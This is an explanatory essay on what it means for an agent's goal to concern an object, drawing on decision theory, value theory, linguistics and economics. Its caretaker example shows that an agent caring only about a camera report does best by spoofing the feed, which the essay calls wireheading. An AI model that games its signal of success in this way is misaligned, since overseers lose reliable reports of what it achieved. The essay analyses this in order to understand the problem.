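# Tying an agent's utility to an object or a token: possession, proxies, and the difference between value and the thing valued

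## What does it mean to tie an agent's utility to an object?

Tying an agent's utility to an object means giving the agent a goal that depends on one particular thing, such as a coin, a cryptographic key or a metal cube on a desk. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person but sometimes a company or a machine. Ordinary descriptions of such goals are less specific than they sound. "She wants the cube" could mean that she wants the cube to stay where it is, that she wants to own it, that she would be content with a report that it is safe, or that she cares only about what it allows its owner to prove. As long as nothing unusual happens, an observer may not be able to tell from her conduct which of these is true.

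The problem arises in several fields. Philosophers ask whether a thing can be valuable for its own sake or only for what it leads to. Economists study money, which people work for although few of them have any use for the paper itself. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to give artificial agents the goals their makers intend, have to write a goal down or train it in, so they cannot ignore the ambiguity. Decision theory provides the vocabulary for stating the problem exactly.

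### Utility and expected utility

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that the agent prefers actions with a higher expected number. "Expected" means averaged by probability: take each outcome the action might have, multiply its utility by its chance, and add up the results. For an action A and its possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where U(o) is the utility of the outcome and P_A(o) is its probability if the agent does A.

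The best choice can depend on the distances between utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

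We measure those distances using gambles, an idea of Frank Ramsey's that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, so "this coin has utility 4" is uninformative unless we know what else is on the scale.

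Decision theorists mostly leave open which outcomes an agent should value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality, which requires an agent's preferences to be coherent but not necessarily sensible. The preferences don't have to be selfish either. A man may prefer his own death to his child's. Someone can also coherently want a cube to stay on a desk for a century after her funeral, even though the preference is odd.

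### Utility belongs to outcomes

A utility function takes outcomes, not objects, as its input. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates this by describing a decision-maker as a small computer program with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a function from outcomes to utilities, and a function from actions to the probabilities of outcomes. In its example, the decision-maker's sister has pneumonia. "Sister lives" has utility 1 and "sister dies" has utility 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so the decision-maker gives her penicillin and will go to considerable trouble to get it. But penicillin has no entry in the utility function. It appears only in an action and in the probabilities of that action's outcomes.

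"The utility of the coin" is short for the utility of some outcome involving the coin. The difficulty starts with choosing which outcome is meant. It could be, for example, that the coin exists, that a certain person has it on Friday, or that she has it on Friday and the shops accept it.

Savage (1972), one of the founders of the theory, defined a consequence in *Foundations of Statistics* as "anything that may happen to the person" and suggested calling consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". Read strictly, this would rule out a goal about the cube itself, because a cube in an empty building is not a state of any person. An agent could want only to have the cube, see it, or feel sure of it. However, Savage's list of possible consequences includes the well-being of other people, the will of God, and finally anything that could concern the person, so the restriction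 seems to come from the label rather than the theory.

Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of decision theory doesn't use the label. Jeffrey took propositions to be the objects of both belief and desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory explains. A proposition can be true or false, and philosophers commonly identify it with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The cube is on the desk at noon on Friday" is the set of all worlds where the cube is there at that time, including worlds in which the agent has died or holds false beliefs about it. Jeffrey's formalism allows an agent to desire exactly that.

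Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a proposition p also shows how one sentence can hide different goals:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

The pᵢ are the different ways in which p could be true, and each is weighted by its probability given p. Let p be "I have this coin", and suppose the chance that shops will accept the coin is 0.9. A shopper who rates an accepted coin at 10 and a refused one at 0 gives p a desirability of 9. A collector who wants this very coin and never means to spend it rates both cases at 10, and so gives p a desirability of 10. Both would pick the coin up from the pavement, but if they learned that shops had stopped taking it, the desirability of p would fall to 0 for the shopper and stay at 10 for the collector.

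We can test what someone's goal is about by asking which further facts would change the utility they assign to an outcome. Savage's theory builds in this test by requiring the description of each outcome to include everything that matters to its evaluation. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is incomplete, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". Likewise, "the cube is on the desk" is a complete description for someone who wants only that, but for someone who values the cube as proof of something, the description must also include whether there are other cubes.

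### Final value, instrumental value and proxies

*Final value* is value that something has for its own sake, and *instrumental value* is value that something has only because it helps to bring about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the contrast through a chain of questions. Why is it good to help people in need? Because it is good that their needs are met. And why is that good? Perhaps because it brings them pleasure. At some point the answer is "it just is", and there the speaker has reached something good for its own sake. (That entry mostly uses the older word "intrinsic" for such value. Some philosophers now keep "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, which leaves room for a thing to have final value on account of its history or its rarity.)

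An object's instrumental value to an agent depends on what the agent believes the object will help bring about. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a man who pockets his car keys because he wants to drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys out again. He really did want the keys, but he stopped wanting them when he learned the chocolate was gone. If he had held on to them anyway, either something would have gone wrong with his planning or the keys would have acquired final value for him.

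Something can also be good for the sake of something else because it indicates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value points out that a medical test result showing that a patient is healthy is good news because it indicates health, though it is not a means to health. Such a result easily becomes a *proxy*, something that an agent measures or pursues in place of what it really wants. The distinction between means and indicators matters because they fail differently. Within limits, more penicillin produces more health, but a patient who bribes the laboratory for a better printout improves only the proxy.

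Many of the things people want are only partly objects. A *quasi-object* can be counted and passed on but is what it is only by rule or acceptance. Banknotes, scores, and cryptographic keys are all quasi-objects. Chess has a similar feature, since whether a move is legal depends on conventions that nobody could discover by examining the pieces. The value of a quasi-object can collapse without any change to the physical item, and the same may be true of an ordinary object. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss the philosopher Monroe Beardsley's example of a rare stamp whose value would disappear if the post office printed a few hundred million more.

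### Four goals for one cube

Suppose a committee awards a prize and casts a single metal cube as proof that its owner won. The winner keeps the cube on an office desk, which a camera films. The mould is still in a workshop across town, and anyone with access to it could cast more cubes. A caretaker has one month and can do one of four things: guard the cube, take it, replace the camera feed with a recording of the cube on the desk, or destroy the mould.

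"The caretaker wants the cube" could mean any of the following.

- **A goal about the object.** The caretaker succeeds if the cube is on the desk at the end of the month, whoever owns it and whoever knows.
- **A goal of possession.** The caretaker succeeds only by personally holding or controlling the cube.
- **A goal about the report.** The caretaker succeeds if the camera feed shows the cube on the desk.
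- **A goal about the role.** The caretaker succeeds if the cube still does its job, which requires that the winner has it and that nobody has cast a copy.

We compare the actions using invented probabilities. Thieves steal an unguarded cube with probability 0.3 and a guarded one with probability 0.1. The camera works with probability 0.9, but a recording always plays. Someone casts copies with probability 0.5 unless the caretaker destroys the mould, and an attempt to destroy it always succeeds. If the caretaker takes the cube, there is a 0.1 chance that somebody notices and puts it back on the desk, where it stays. All these events are independent. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, an action's expected utility is its probability of success.

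| Action | Object: cube is on the desk | Possession: caretaker has it | Report: camera shows it | Role: it still proves the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the cube | **0.90** | 0 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Take the cube | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Feed the camera a recording | 0.70 | 0 | **1.00** | 0.35 |
| Destroy the mould | 0.70 | 0 | 0.63 | **0.70** |

The entry for guarding under the report goal, for example, is the chance that the cube is still there times the chance that the camera works, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The bold figures mark the best action for each goal, which is different in every case. The recording makes success certain for a caretaker who wants the report, but the cube is no safer than if the caretaker had stayed at home. Getting the signal of success directly, without bringing about what it was meant to indicate, is called *wireheading*. Destroying the mould doesn't make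 the cube safer either, but it doubles the chance that the cube can still serve as proof, from 0.35 to 0.70, by changing something in a workshop several miles away.

Under tame conditions, agents with quite different goals can all end up guarding the cube on the desk. If the cabinet containing the camera line is locked, the caretaker can't tamper with the recording, and one who wants only the report will guard the cube, because 0.81 is then the highest figure in that column. If the chance of copying falls from 0.5 to below about 0.22, guarding also becomes the best action for a caretaker who wants the cube to work as proof. And if the winner is the caretaker, a cube on the desk is also in the agent's possession.

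The caretakers' goals really do differ, though a month of watching them guard the cube may not reveal it. This is true on either of two views of preference. Some economists hold that preferences merely represent an agent's choices, or its dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choices. Even on the economists' view the caretakers differ, because dispositions cover choices that an agent has not yet faced, and the caretakers would act differently if somebody unlocked the cabinet.

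An agent can also have a mixture of goals, and the goal with the most weight need not determine what it does. Suppose a caretaker cares partly that the cube is on the desk, with weight w, and partly that it still proves the win, with weight 1 − w. Guarding is then worth 0.45 + 0.45w, and destroying the mould is worth 0.70 whatever w is, so the caretaker will guard the cube only if w is above roughly 0.56. If w is 0.55, the caretaker will still leave the desk to destroy the mould, even though keeping the cube there is more than half of its goal.

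So a goal about the object is coherent and distinct from goals about possession, the report or the role. It is still unclear whether anyone can specify such a goal, get an agent to learn it, and have the agent keep it, without it turning into one of the others. Specifying it means finding a condition that is true of this cube and false of a copy or a picture. Learning it is hard because the agent learns about the cube only through reports, and in most of its experience the report and the cube will have agreed. Keeping it may be hard because the agent may come to understand the world in terms that have no obvious place for "the cube", or other people may start casting cubes by the thousand. Ordinary language most encourages the change to a goal about possession, since wanting a thing and wanting to have it sound like the same desire.

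## Does wanting a thing come down to wanting to have it?

Some linguists think the two desires sound alike because of grammar. On their view, "she wants the cube" contains an unpronounced verb, roughly "have". If so, English speakers are talking about possession whenever they say that someone wants a thing, and "want the cube" would be the wrong phrase for a goal that concerns the cube but not having it.

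### The hidden "have"

The philosopher W. V. Quine sketched the idea that wanting a thing is wanting to have it in 1960, and the linguists James McCawley and John Robert Ross worked it out in the 1970s. They argued that "Mary wants a car" comes from "Mary wants to have a car" by a rule that deletes the second verb. Marcel den Dikken, Richard Larson and Peter Ludlow took up the proposal in *Intentional "transitive" verbs and concealed complement clauses* (1996). In *Intensional transitive verbs and abstract clausal complementation* (2018), they argue that a verb like "want" never really takes a plain object. In "Max wanted Boris", the verb is followed by a clause that is mostly silent.

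The oldest evidence comes from expressions of time. Marušič and Žaucer (2006), in *On the Complement of the Intensional Transitive Want*, offer the sentence "Yesterday, John wanted your car tomorrow." A listener can make sense of this, but not of "Yesterday, John painted your car tomorrow." "Tomorrow" must give the time of something other than the wanting, which happened yesterday, and the only candidate left is John's having the car. Similarly, "She wants a car tomorrow" means that she wants now to have a car tomorrow.

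Pronouns also suggest that wanting a thing means wanting to have it. In "Joe wants some horses, but his mother won't allow it", "it" can't refer to the horses, because the pronoun would then be "them". Joe's mother is forbidding him to have horses, although the sentence has no spoken "have". Comparisons give similar evidence. "John wants more toys than Ben" can mean more than Ben wants or more than Ben *has*, and the second reading needs an unspoken "have". That reading disappears with "got", since "John got more toys than Ben" compares only what the two boys got.

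"Want" and "have" also match in finer shades of meaning. *Wanting, having and getting* (Harley 2003) reports Jacqueline Guéron's observation that "John has a car" suggests he owns one, while "John has the car" suggests he is using it for now. "John wants a car" and "John wants the car" differ in the same way.

Harley also found sentences that don't fit the theory. John can want a compliment, a kiss or a pat on the back, but he wants to *get* a compliment, not to *have* one, because a compliment is over as soon as somebody gives it. But "get" can't replace "have" everywhere, since a man who wants a daughter doesn't exactly want to get one. Harley concludes that the silent element is smaller than either verb, a kind of abstract preposition that "have", "get" and "give" all contain.

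Marušič and Žaucer object that "want" would then behave like "get", which it doesn't, since nobody can say "Yesterday, I got new shoes tomorrow." They prefer two separate silent verbs, one meaning "have" and one meaning "get". They also deny that either is just the ordinary verb left unpronounced, because some idioms with "have", such as "have a blast", don't work with "want".

The linguists in this dispute agree that "want" relates a person to a state of affairs, and that with a plain object the state is usually one of having or getting. The evidence for this is good, but it gives much less support to the idea that wanting is about possession, because "have" covers many relations besides ownership. A man can have a daughter, a cold or a bad reputation without owning any of them. In "The doctor had the splinter out in no time", an example Harley borrows from Andrew McIntyre, the doctor's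 aim was to get something out of a patient's body. The cube's owner has the cube in a much stronger sense, which grammar doesn't supply.

Some wants don't fit the paraphrase "want to have", even loosely. A dying woman who wants peace in her country wants there to be peace, not to have it, since she will soon be unable to have anything. If her sentence contains a silent verb, it is closer to "be". Speakers can also make clear that they don't mean having by using "want" with an explicit clause, as in "She wants the cube to stay on the desk". In another of Harley's examples, "Mary wants Bill off the team", Mary doesn't want to have Bill.

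The hidden "have" also doesn't extend to every verb for being drawn to a thing or repelled by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, the evidence for a silent clause is strong after "want" and "need" but much weaker after verbs of searching. "Physics will need some new computers next year" can mean that the department should get them next year, even if the need arises sooner. "Physics will shop for some new computers next year" can only mean that the shopping happens next year. So the hidden "have" looks like an abbreviation that comes with a few verbs. It is sensible because most things people say they want are things to have, and a speaker who means something else can say so.

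### This sloop or any sloop

"She wants a sloop" also leaves open whether she wants a particular boat. In 1956 Quine pointed out that "I want a sloop" (a sloop is a small sailing boat with one mast) has two readings. I may want a certain boat in the harbour, or I may want what Quine called "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do and there is no particular boat that I want.

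Not every verb allows both a specific and an unspecific reading. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus can look for a member of his family "but no particular one", but he can't embrace one that way. He can also look for a specific relative without knowing that she is a relative, as he would if he looked for Jocasta. People can also want or look for things that don't exist, such as a fountain of eternal youth.

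The two desires for a sloop correspond to two utility functions. If *s* is the boat in the harbour, they are:

U_this(o) = 1 if the agent has *s* in outcome o, and 0 otherwise

U_any(o) = 1 if there is some sloop x such that the agent has x in outcome o, and 0 otherwise

These functions lead to different actions. Suppose two sloop owners are each willing to sell with probability 0.6, independently, and *s* belongs to the first. A buyer who wants *s* has a 0.6 chance of success and gains nothing by calling the second owner. A buyer who wants any sloop raises her chance from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 by calling both, so she should make the second call if it lowers her utility by less than 0.24. But if the harbour contains only one sloop, both buyers make one call to the same owner, and an onlooker can't tell them apart.

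Whether a goal concerns a particular object is independent of whether it concerns possession. A person may want to have *s*, or to have some sloop or other. She may also want *s* to go on existing in a museum she will never visit, or want there to be sloops somewhere in the world. We can test whether her goal is particular by asking whether she would mind if someone replaced the boat overnight with an equally good one, and whether it is possessive by asking whether she would mind if the boat stayed the same but its owner changed.

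In the survey *Intensionality and Propositionalism*, Liefke (2023) observes that Quine failed to separate the two readings from another peculiarity of "want", which is that whether someone wants a thing can depend on how they think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a thirsty man who believes that H₂O is a kind of rat poison. He wants some water but doesn't want any H₂O, although water is H₂O. "Need" doesn't work this way, because he needs H₂O whatever he believes.

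This is a problem for the idea that a desire is simply for a set of possible worlds. The worlds in which the man drinks water are exactly the worlds in which he drinks H₂O, so a utility function defined on worlds must assign them the same utility. Decision theory can still explain what he does by treating his mistake as an error in his probabilities. He thinks that drinking from the bottle marked "H₂O" will probably kill him, and he assigns a low utility to dying. Similarly, a caretaker who walks past the cube on the desk because he believes the real one is in a safe may care about the right cube but be wrong about where it is. If we knew what he did but not what he believed, we would misread his goal.

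### Is every desire for a proposition?

The counterpart of the linguists' silent clause in the philosophy of mind is *propositionalism*, the view that attitudes such as desire, fear and liking are fundamentally attitudes to propositions. *Objectualism* is the view that some of these attitudes are directed at an object or a property, and that their content needs no "that" clause. If Jenny desires chocolate, a propositionalist thinks she must desire *that* something be the case with chocolate, while an objectualist thinks she may just desire chocolate.

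Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, defends the first view with an example. Jenny desires the actor Johnny Depp, and so does Charles, who is a cannibal. Jenny wants to make love to Depp, and Charles wants to eat him. If the object of each desire is simply Depp, they have the same desire, which seems plainly wrong. An objectualist could say that they desire the same man for different reasons. Sinhababu replies that the difference in reasons must come from some difference in their minds, and the easiest way to state that difference is with two propositions.

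His other main argument is that desires for states of affairs explain actions that desires for objects don't. Jenny also wants chocolate and a diamond necklace. Given the opportunity, she will eat the chocolate and wear the necklace, not the other way round. We can predict this if we know which states of affairs she desires, but not if we know only which objects she desires. The same is true of a dog who tries to eat his meat and mate with Lassie. Paul Thagard had argued that most animals can't have such complicated desires because they can't represent themselves or abstract relations. On his view, a rat wants food, not that it should have food. Sinhababu answers, following Timothy Schroeder, that the dog doesn't need to think about eating in the abstract. Whatever makes him try to eat the meat, instead of putting it in another dog's mouth, is part of what makes his desire a desire that he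 eat it.

Objectualists could say that the difference lies in the attitude rather than the object. Jenny would then have a *desire-to-eat* directed at chocolate and a *desire-to-wear* directed at the necklace. Sinhababu objects that this creates a separate attitude for every verb and can't explain what these attitudes have in common, which is that each one motivates action, pleases the person when she imagines success, and directs her attention. Everyone in the debate already needs propositions as the contents of beliefs, so using them for desires too adds no new commitment.

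These arguments seem convincing for desire, but they don't support the view that wanting a thing is wanting to have it. Sinhababu's general formula is "desiring x is desiring that some x-involving state of affairs obtain". Owning a desired thing is only one of his examples of ways to interact with it. Others include smoking it, wearing it and causing it to exist. He also admits that he has no rule for working out which state of affairs a person has in mind when she names only the object, so a listener has to know something about her.

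The objectualists have better cases among attitudes other than desire. Michelle Montague accepts that belief is propositional and doesn't directly attack the propositional view of desire. She argues that desire depends on something more basic, liking, and that liking chocolate isn't short for liking to have chocolate. Sinhababu points out that people can like different things about chocolate. Tim likes to taste it and Lou likes to look at its smooth brown surface, so they don't share a liking. He adds a third person, who has a sentimental attachment to the taste of chocolate and is pleased just that it occurs somewhere in the universe. Her liking has nothing to do with having any chocolate. Sinhababu uses her case against the objectualists, because "likes the taste of chocolate" is true of both her and Tim.

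In *Limits of propositionalism*, Grzankowski (2016) replies that some attitudes are about things without having any propositional content concerning them. In earlier work he had described two creatures that have never met a snake and led identical lives. One of them, Adam, has an evolved disposition to fear snakes, and the other doesn't. Grzankowski sees no proposition that Adam fears and the other doesn't. Sinhababu suggests that Adam fears being near snakes, since his fright grows as a snake approaches and doesn't depend on, say, whether the snake is coiled into the shape of a letter.

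That reply is weaker than his case about desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that fearing someone isn't the same as fearing to meet him, because you might fear meeting a gentle person who has a dangerous infection. Someone who thinks snakes are harmless but diseased would also fear being near them. "Adam fears being near snakes" predicts when he will be frightened, but it leaves out that he fears the snakes themselves.

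Love is an even harder case because, as Sinhababu accepts, people love individuals and not propositions. He suggests that loving someone may still consist of many propositional attitudes, including a desire, for its own sake, that the beloved be happy and a desire that the beloved not be destroyed. He thinks it is too early to say whether love involves anything more. Merricks (2009), in *Propositional Attitudes?*, goes further than most objectualists and argues that desire and fear are never propositional attitudes, even when a "that" clause completely expresses their content. Sinhababu says that Merricks is attacking a stronger form of propositionalism than his own, which requires only that a desire be satisfied exactly when the relevant proposition is true.

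The propositional view, that every desire is for a state of affairs, is convenient for utility functions. Utilities belong to outcomes, so if the view is right, a complete utility function could in principle record everything the agent wants. An objectualist, who holds that some desires are for objects themselves, can't record those desires by simply assigning a utility to each object.

An objectualist can still use a utility function, but has to treat it as a record of the preferences that an attitude produces. Suppose a sailor loves an old sloop. While she is healthy, she wants to sail it. When she becomes ill, she wants it to go to an owner who will look after it, and if the hull starts to rot, she wants somebody to repair it, whoever owns it. A museum offers to preserve the boat forever on condition that it never sails again. A propositionalist identifies her love with the whole set of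 such preferences, including one about the museum that she may not have thought about before. The objectualist holds that the preferences come from her love, and that the sailor has to consult it before assigning a utility to the museum's offer.

We can't tell from her choices which of them is right, because both can assign the same numbers. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point about accounts that identify beliefs and desires by their role in decision theory. These accounts leave open what the objects of those attitudes are, and if one candidate meets the theory's constraints, many others will too. But the propositionalist and the objectualist could give different advice to someone who wanted to pass the sailor's goal on to another agent. The propositionalist would try to make the list of preferences longer and more accurate, while the objectualist would expect any finite list to miss something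 the sailor would have recognised. Neither would give "the sailor has the sloop" as the whole goal, since at some point she would rather give it away.

### Valuing what one will never use

Economists build having into their theory more literally than English grammar does. In the standard theory of the consumer, a person chooses a bundle of goods (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the amount of good i that she herself consumes. She picks the bundle that gives her the most utility among those she can afford:

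maximise u(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ m

where the p's are prices and m is her income. A sloop that belongs to somebody else isn't in her bundle, so nothing that happens to it can change u. This is a simplification that suits the study of shopping, and the mathematics doesn't depend on it. We can add a variable q for the condition of something she neither buys nor holds, such as a canyon or a population of seabirds, and write her utility as u(x, q).

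If q affects her utility even though she will never visit the canyon or see the birds, economists say that the canyon or the birds have *existence value* for her. The economist John Krutilla is usually credited with bringing the idea into the subject. We can measure it in money as the largest sum W that she would pay to prevent the loss. Treating everything else she consumes as money, W is the sum that makes her indifferent:

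u(m − W, canyon intact) = u(m, canyon flooded)

If a person's utility is her money in dollars, plus 40 when the canyon is intact, then W, the most she would pay to keep it intact, is $40. Utility theory can represent this preference even though her payment gets her neither the canyon nor a ticket to it.

It is harder to find out whether anyone is like her. People who use a canyon show what it is worth to them by paying for petrol, hotels and entrance tickets, but people who value only its existence buy nothing connected with it. Economists therefore survey them, using a method called *contingent valuation*. Respondents typically read about the place, a programme that would protect it and how they would pay, often through a tax. They then say whether they would vote for the programme at a stated price, which varies between respondents. If 70% would vote yes at $10, half at $30 and a quarter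 at $100, the median willingness to pay is $30. Researchers can use the method after an oil spill to estimate the loss to people who live nowhere near the coast.

Critics complain that the answers often barely respond to how much the programme would save. Suppose one group of respondents would pay an average of $50 to save 1,000 birds, and another would pay $52.50 to save 10,000 (these figures are invented). If both groups value birds in the same way, the first 1,000 birds are worth 5 cents each and the next 9,000 about 0.03 cents each, some 180 times less. We would expect the value of extra birds to fall as the number rises, but this is a very steep fall for people who care about each bird for its own sake.

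One explanation, suggested by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, is that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction, and the amount they state has little to do with the birds. One yes can give a person the satisfaction of having supported a good cause, and that satisfaction needn't be ten times greater when the cause is ten times larger.

Defenders of the method reply that answers do rise with quantity in many surveys, and they blame flat answers on vague questions or on programmes that respondents didn't believe would work. A person who expects both programmes to save about the same number of birds has no reason to pay much more for the one that promises more. She may also care about the birds without valuing each additional one equally. If she wants the species to survive on that coast, and 1,000 birds are enough for that, the smaller programme already gives her nearly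 everything she wants.

The last possibility shows why a flat answer is ambiguous, since a respondent buying satisfaction and a respondent who cares about the species could both write down $50 for either number of birds. To tell them apart, the survey would have to vary whether the species survives while keeping the act of supporting a good cause the same. For example, it could describe one programme that leaves enough birds to breed and another that leaves slightly too few. Even then, the survey would record only what people say they would pay.

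### Caring about the result and caring about having given

Real donations avoid the last problem, and economists have a model for what they might reveal. James Andreoni made *warm glow* the standard term for the satisfaction that people get from giving itself, as distinct from whatever their gift achieves. In his model a donor's utility has three arguments:

U(x, G, g)

Here x is what the donor spends on herself, g is her own gift, and G is the total the charity receives, including her gift. A donor who cares only about x and G is a pure altruist, while one who cares only about x and g gives only for the warm glow. Most people presumably care about all three.

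The standard test relies on a pure altruist not minding whose money reaches the charity. Suppose she has $100, other people give $40, and she chooses to give $20, leaving her with $80 and the charity with $60. The government then taxes her $10 and passes it to the charity. If she cuts her gift to $10, she again has $80 and the charity again has $60. Every option she has now was also available before the tax, and she chose this one, so she will choose it again. The tax replaces her gift dollar for dollar, which economists call complete *crowding out*. A donor who wants the glow of giving will cut her gift by much less, because paying a tax gives her little of that glow.

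In a second test, a sponsor promises to bring the charity's total to $60 whatever the donor does, so every dollar she gives saves the sponsor a dollar and gains the charity nothing. A pure altruist would keep her money. Anyone who still gives must have a reason other than the charity's total.

We can see how much each test establishes by comparing three invented donors. Each starts with $100, and other people give $40. Ana is a pure altruist with utility 4 ln x + 3 ln G. Ben wants the warm glow of giving and has utility 4 ln x + ln g. Cleo has decided that her fair share is $20 and wants that much of her money to reach the charity, whether she gives it or the government takes it.

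| Situation | Ana: the total | Ben: having given | Cleo: her fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| A $10 tax on the donor goes to the charity | $10 | $18 | $10 |
| Other people give $10 more | $14.29 | $20 | $20 |
| A sponsor fixes the total at $60 | $0 | $20 | $20 |

The tax separates Ben from the other two, but it makes Cleo look like a pure altruist, although she doesn't care what the charity ends up with. Extra giving by other people and the sponsor's promise each separate Ana from the other two, but neither distinguishes Ben from Cleo. An economist needs at least two of these tests to tell all three apart, and the tests work this well only because each donor has a single motive. In practice, gifts tend to fall when other money arrives, though by less than they would under pure altruism, and some people go on giving when their gift changes nothing. We'd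 expect this from people with mixed motives, but also from a population containing some Anas and some Bens, or from altruists who don't trust the sponsor to keep the promise.

If the charity protects seabirds, none of the three donors is trying to own a bird. Ana wants something to be true of the birds, to the extent that money can bring it about, while Ben and Cleo want something to be true of themselves. All three begin by giving $20, and someone who saw only those gifts could rule out possession as their goal, but little else.

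## Is the value in the thing itself or in a fact about it?

Ana may value the seabirds themselves and so want them to survive, or she may value the fact that they survive and care about the birds only because they are part of that fact. Philosophers have argued about this for over a century, and the answer matters when someone offers to replace a valuable thing with one that is equally good or slightly better.

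### Intrinsic value and value for its own sake

G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped the debate, thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, not on its history, its rarity or what anybody does with it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that he also thought anything exactly like a valuable thing must be intrinsically valuable to the same degree. So an atom-for-atom duplicate of the prize cube would have whatever intrinsic value the cube has, although nobody won it.

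Philosophers traditionally took "valuable in itself" and "valuable for its own sake" to mean the same thing. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that they belong to two separate distinctions. As Langton (2007) explains it, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how things have value, in themselves or from another source, while "as an end" and "as a means" describe how we value them. So we could value something as an end even if its value comes from another source. Korsgaard's examples include mink coats and beautifully enamelled frying pans. A cook may love such a pan partly for its own sake, but only because people use pans for frying.

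Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Korsgaard that things can have final value without intrinsic value, but they think her main argument for this fails. She says the source of a thing's value may lie in our desires. Suppose a man's desire for a vase gives it value. If he desires it for its shape, its value still depends on its shape, which is a property of the vase alone, so the value is intrinsic in Moore's sense. A counterexample to the view that final value must be intrinsic has to be something people value *for* its relation to something else.

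Shelly Kagan's example is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Another pen might be physically identical, but Lincoln didn't sign anything with it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and, from John O'Neill, a wilderness that is valuable because people have never touched it.

One objection is that the dress is just a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for connection may explain how someone came to value the dress without being what that person values it for. They also point out that the wilderness, like the canyon with existence value, would keep its value for us even if we could never visit it. This shows that people can value such things for their own sake, though some of Diana's admirers may well value the dress only as a means of feeling connected to her.

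### Moving the value to a fact

Moore's supporters can also reply that the value lies in the fact that Diana's dress exists rather than in the dress. Having belonged to Diana is an external property of the dress but an internal part of that fact, so the fact could have intrinsic value in Moore's sense. Kagan himself seems to have thought this might work.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that placing the value in a fact about the thing gets the order of explanation wrong. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that we always value the existence of what we value. Someone can treasure the dress without thinking the world is better for having it. And several facts might have the value. Perhaps it is good that the dress exists, or perhaps it would only be bad if it ceased to exist, or only if somebody destroyed it on purpose.

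Anyone writing a utility function has to choose among these facts. In the table, each column turns one of them into a utility function.

| What happens | Good that the dress exists | Bad if it ceases to exist | Bad if someone destroys it on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever makes the dress | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its owners preserve it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An accidental fire destroys it | 0 | −1 | 0 |
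| Somebody burns it deliberately | 0 | −1 | −1 |

An agent with the first function would go to some trouble to have the dress made. An agent with the second would try to prevent anyone from making it, since a dress that doesn't exist can't be lost. An agent with the third would do nothing about an accidental fire. All three would stop a vandal, so "she values the dress" might describe any of them.

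One reason to trace all value back to facts is that values are easier to add up if they all belong to the same sort of thing. A deeper reason is the idea that to be valuable is to be worth preferring or promoting. We promote states of affairs, and if propositionalists are right, we prefer states of affairs too. If promoting is the only proper response to value, then only states of affairs can be valuable.

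Elizabeth Anderson thinks we primarily value people and things rather than facts about them, and that we do so by loving, respecting or admiring them. Someone who loves a gravely ill man may hope that he dies quickly, so loving him isn't the same as wanting him to go on existing. T. M. Scanlon makes a similar point about friendship. A man who betrayed one friend to make several new ones wouldn't be showing how much he valued friendship. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are more moderate. They think some values call for promotion and others for different responses, such as protecting a wilderness or cherishing a dress, so we don't need to attribute all value to facts.

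Scanlon's example counts against a utility function equal to the number of friendships in the world, because the betrayal would increase that number. It doesn't count against every utility function, since a man could give the highest utility to outcomes in which he never betrays this friend. As with the sailor's love for her sloop, a utility function can represent the choices that come from valuing something, but often not if it measures only how much of the valuable thing there is.

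### Cohen's case for keeping what we have

G. A. Cohen developed this last thought into an argument against replacing valuable things. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a conservatism he describes as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", which holds even when something of greater value would replace it. Cohen was a Marxist, and this conservatism wasn't a political programme.

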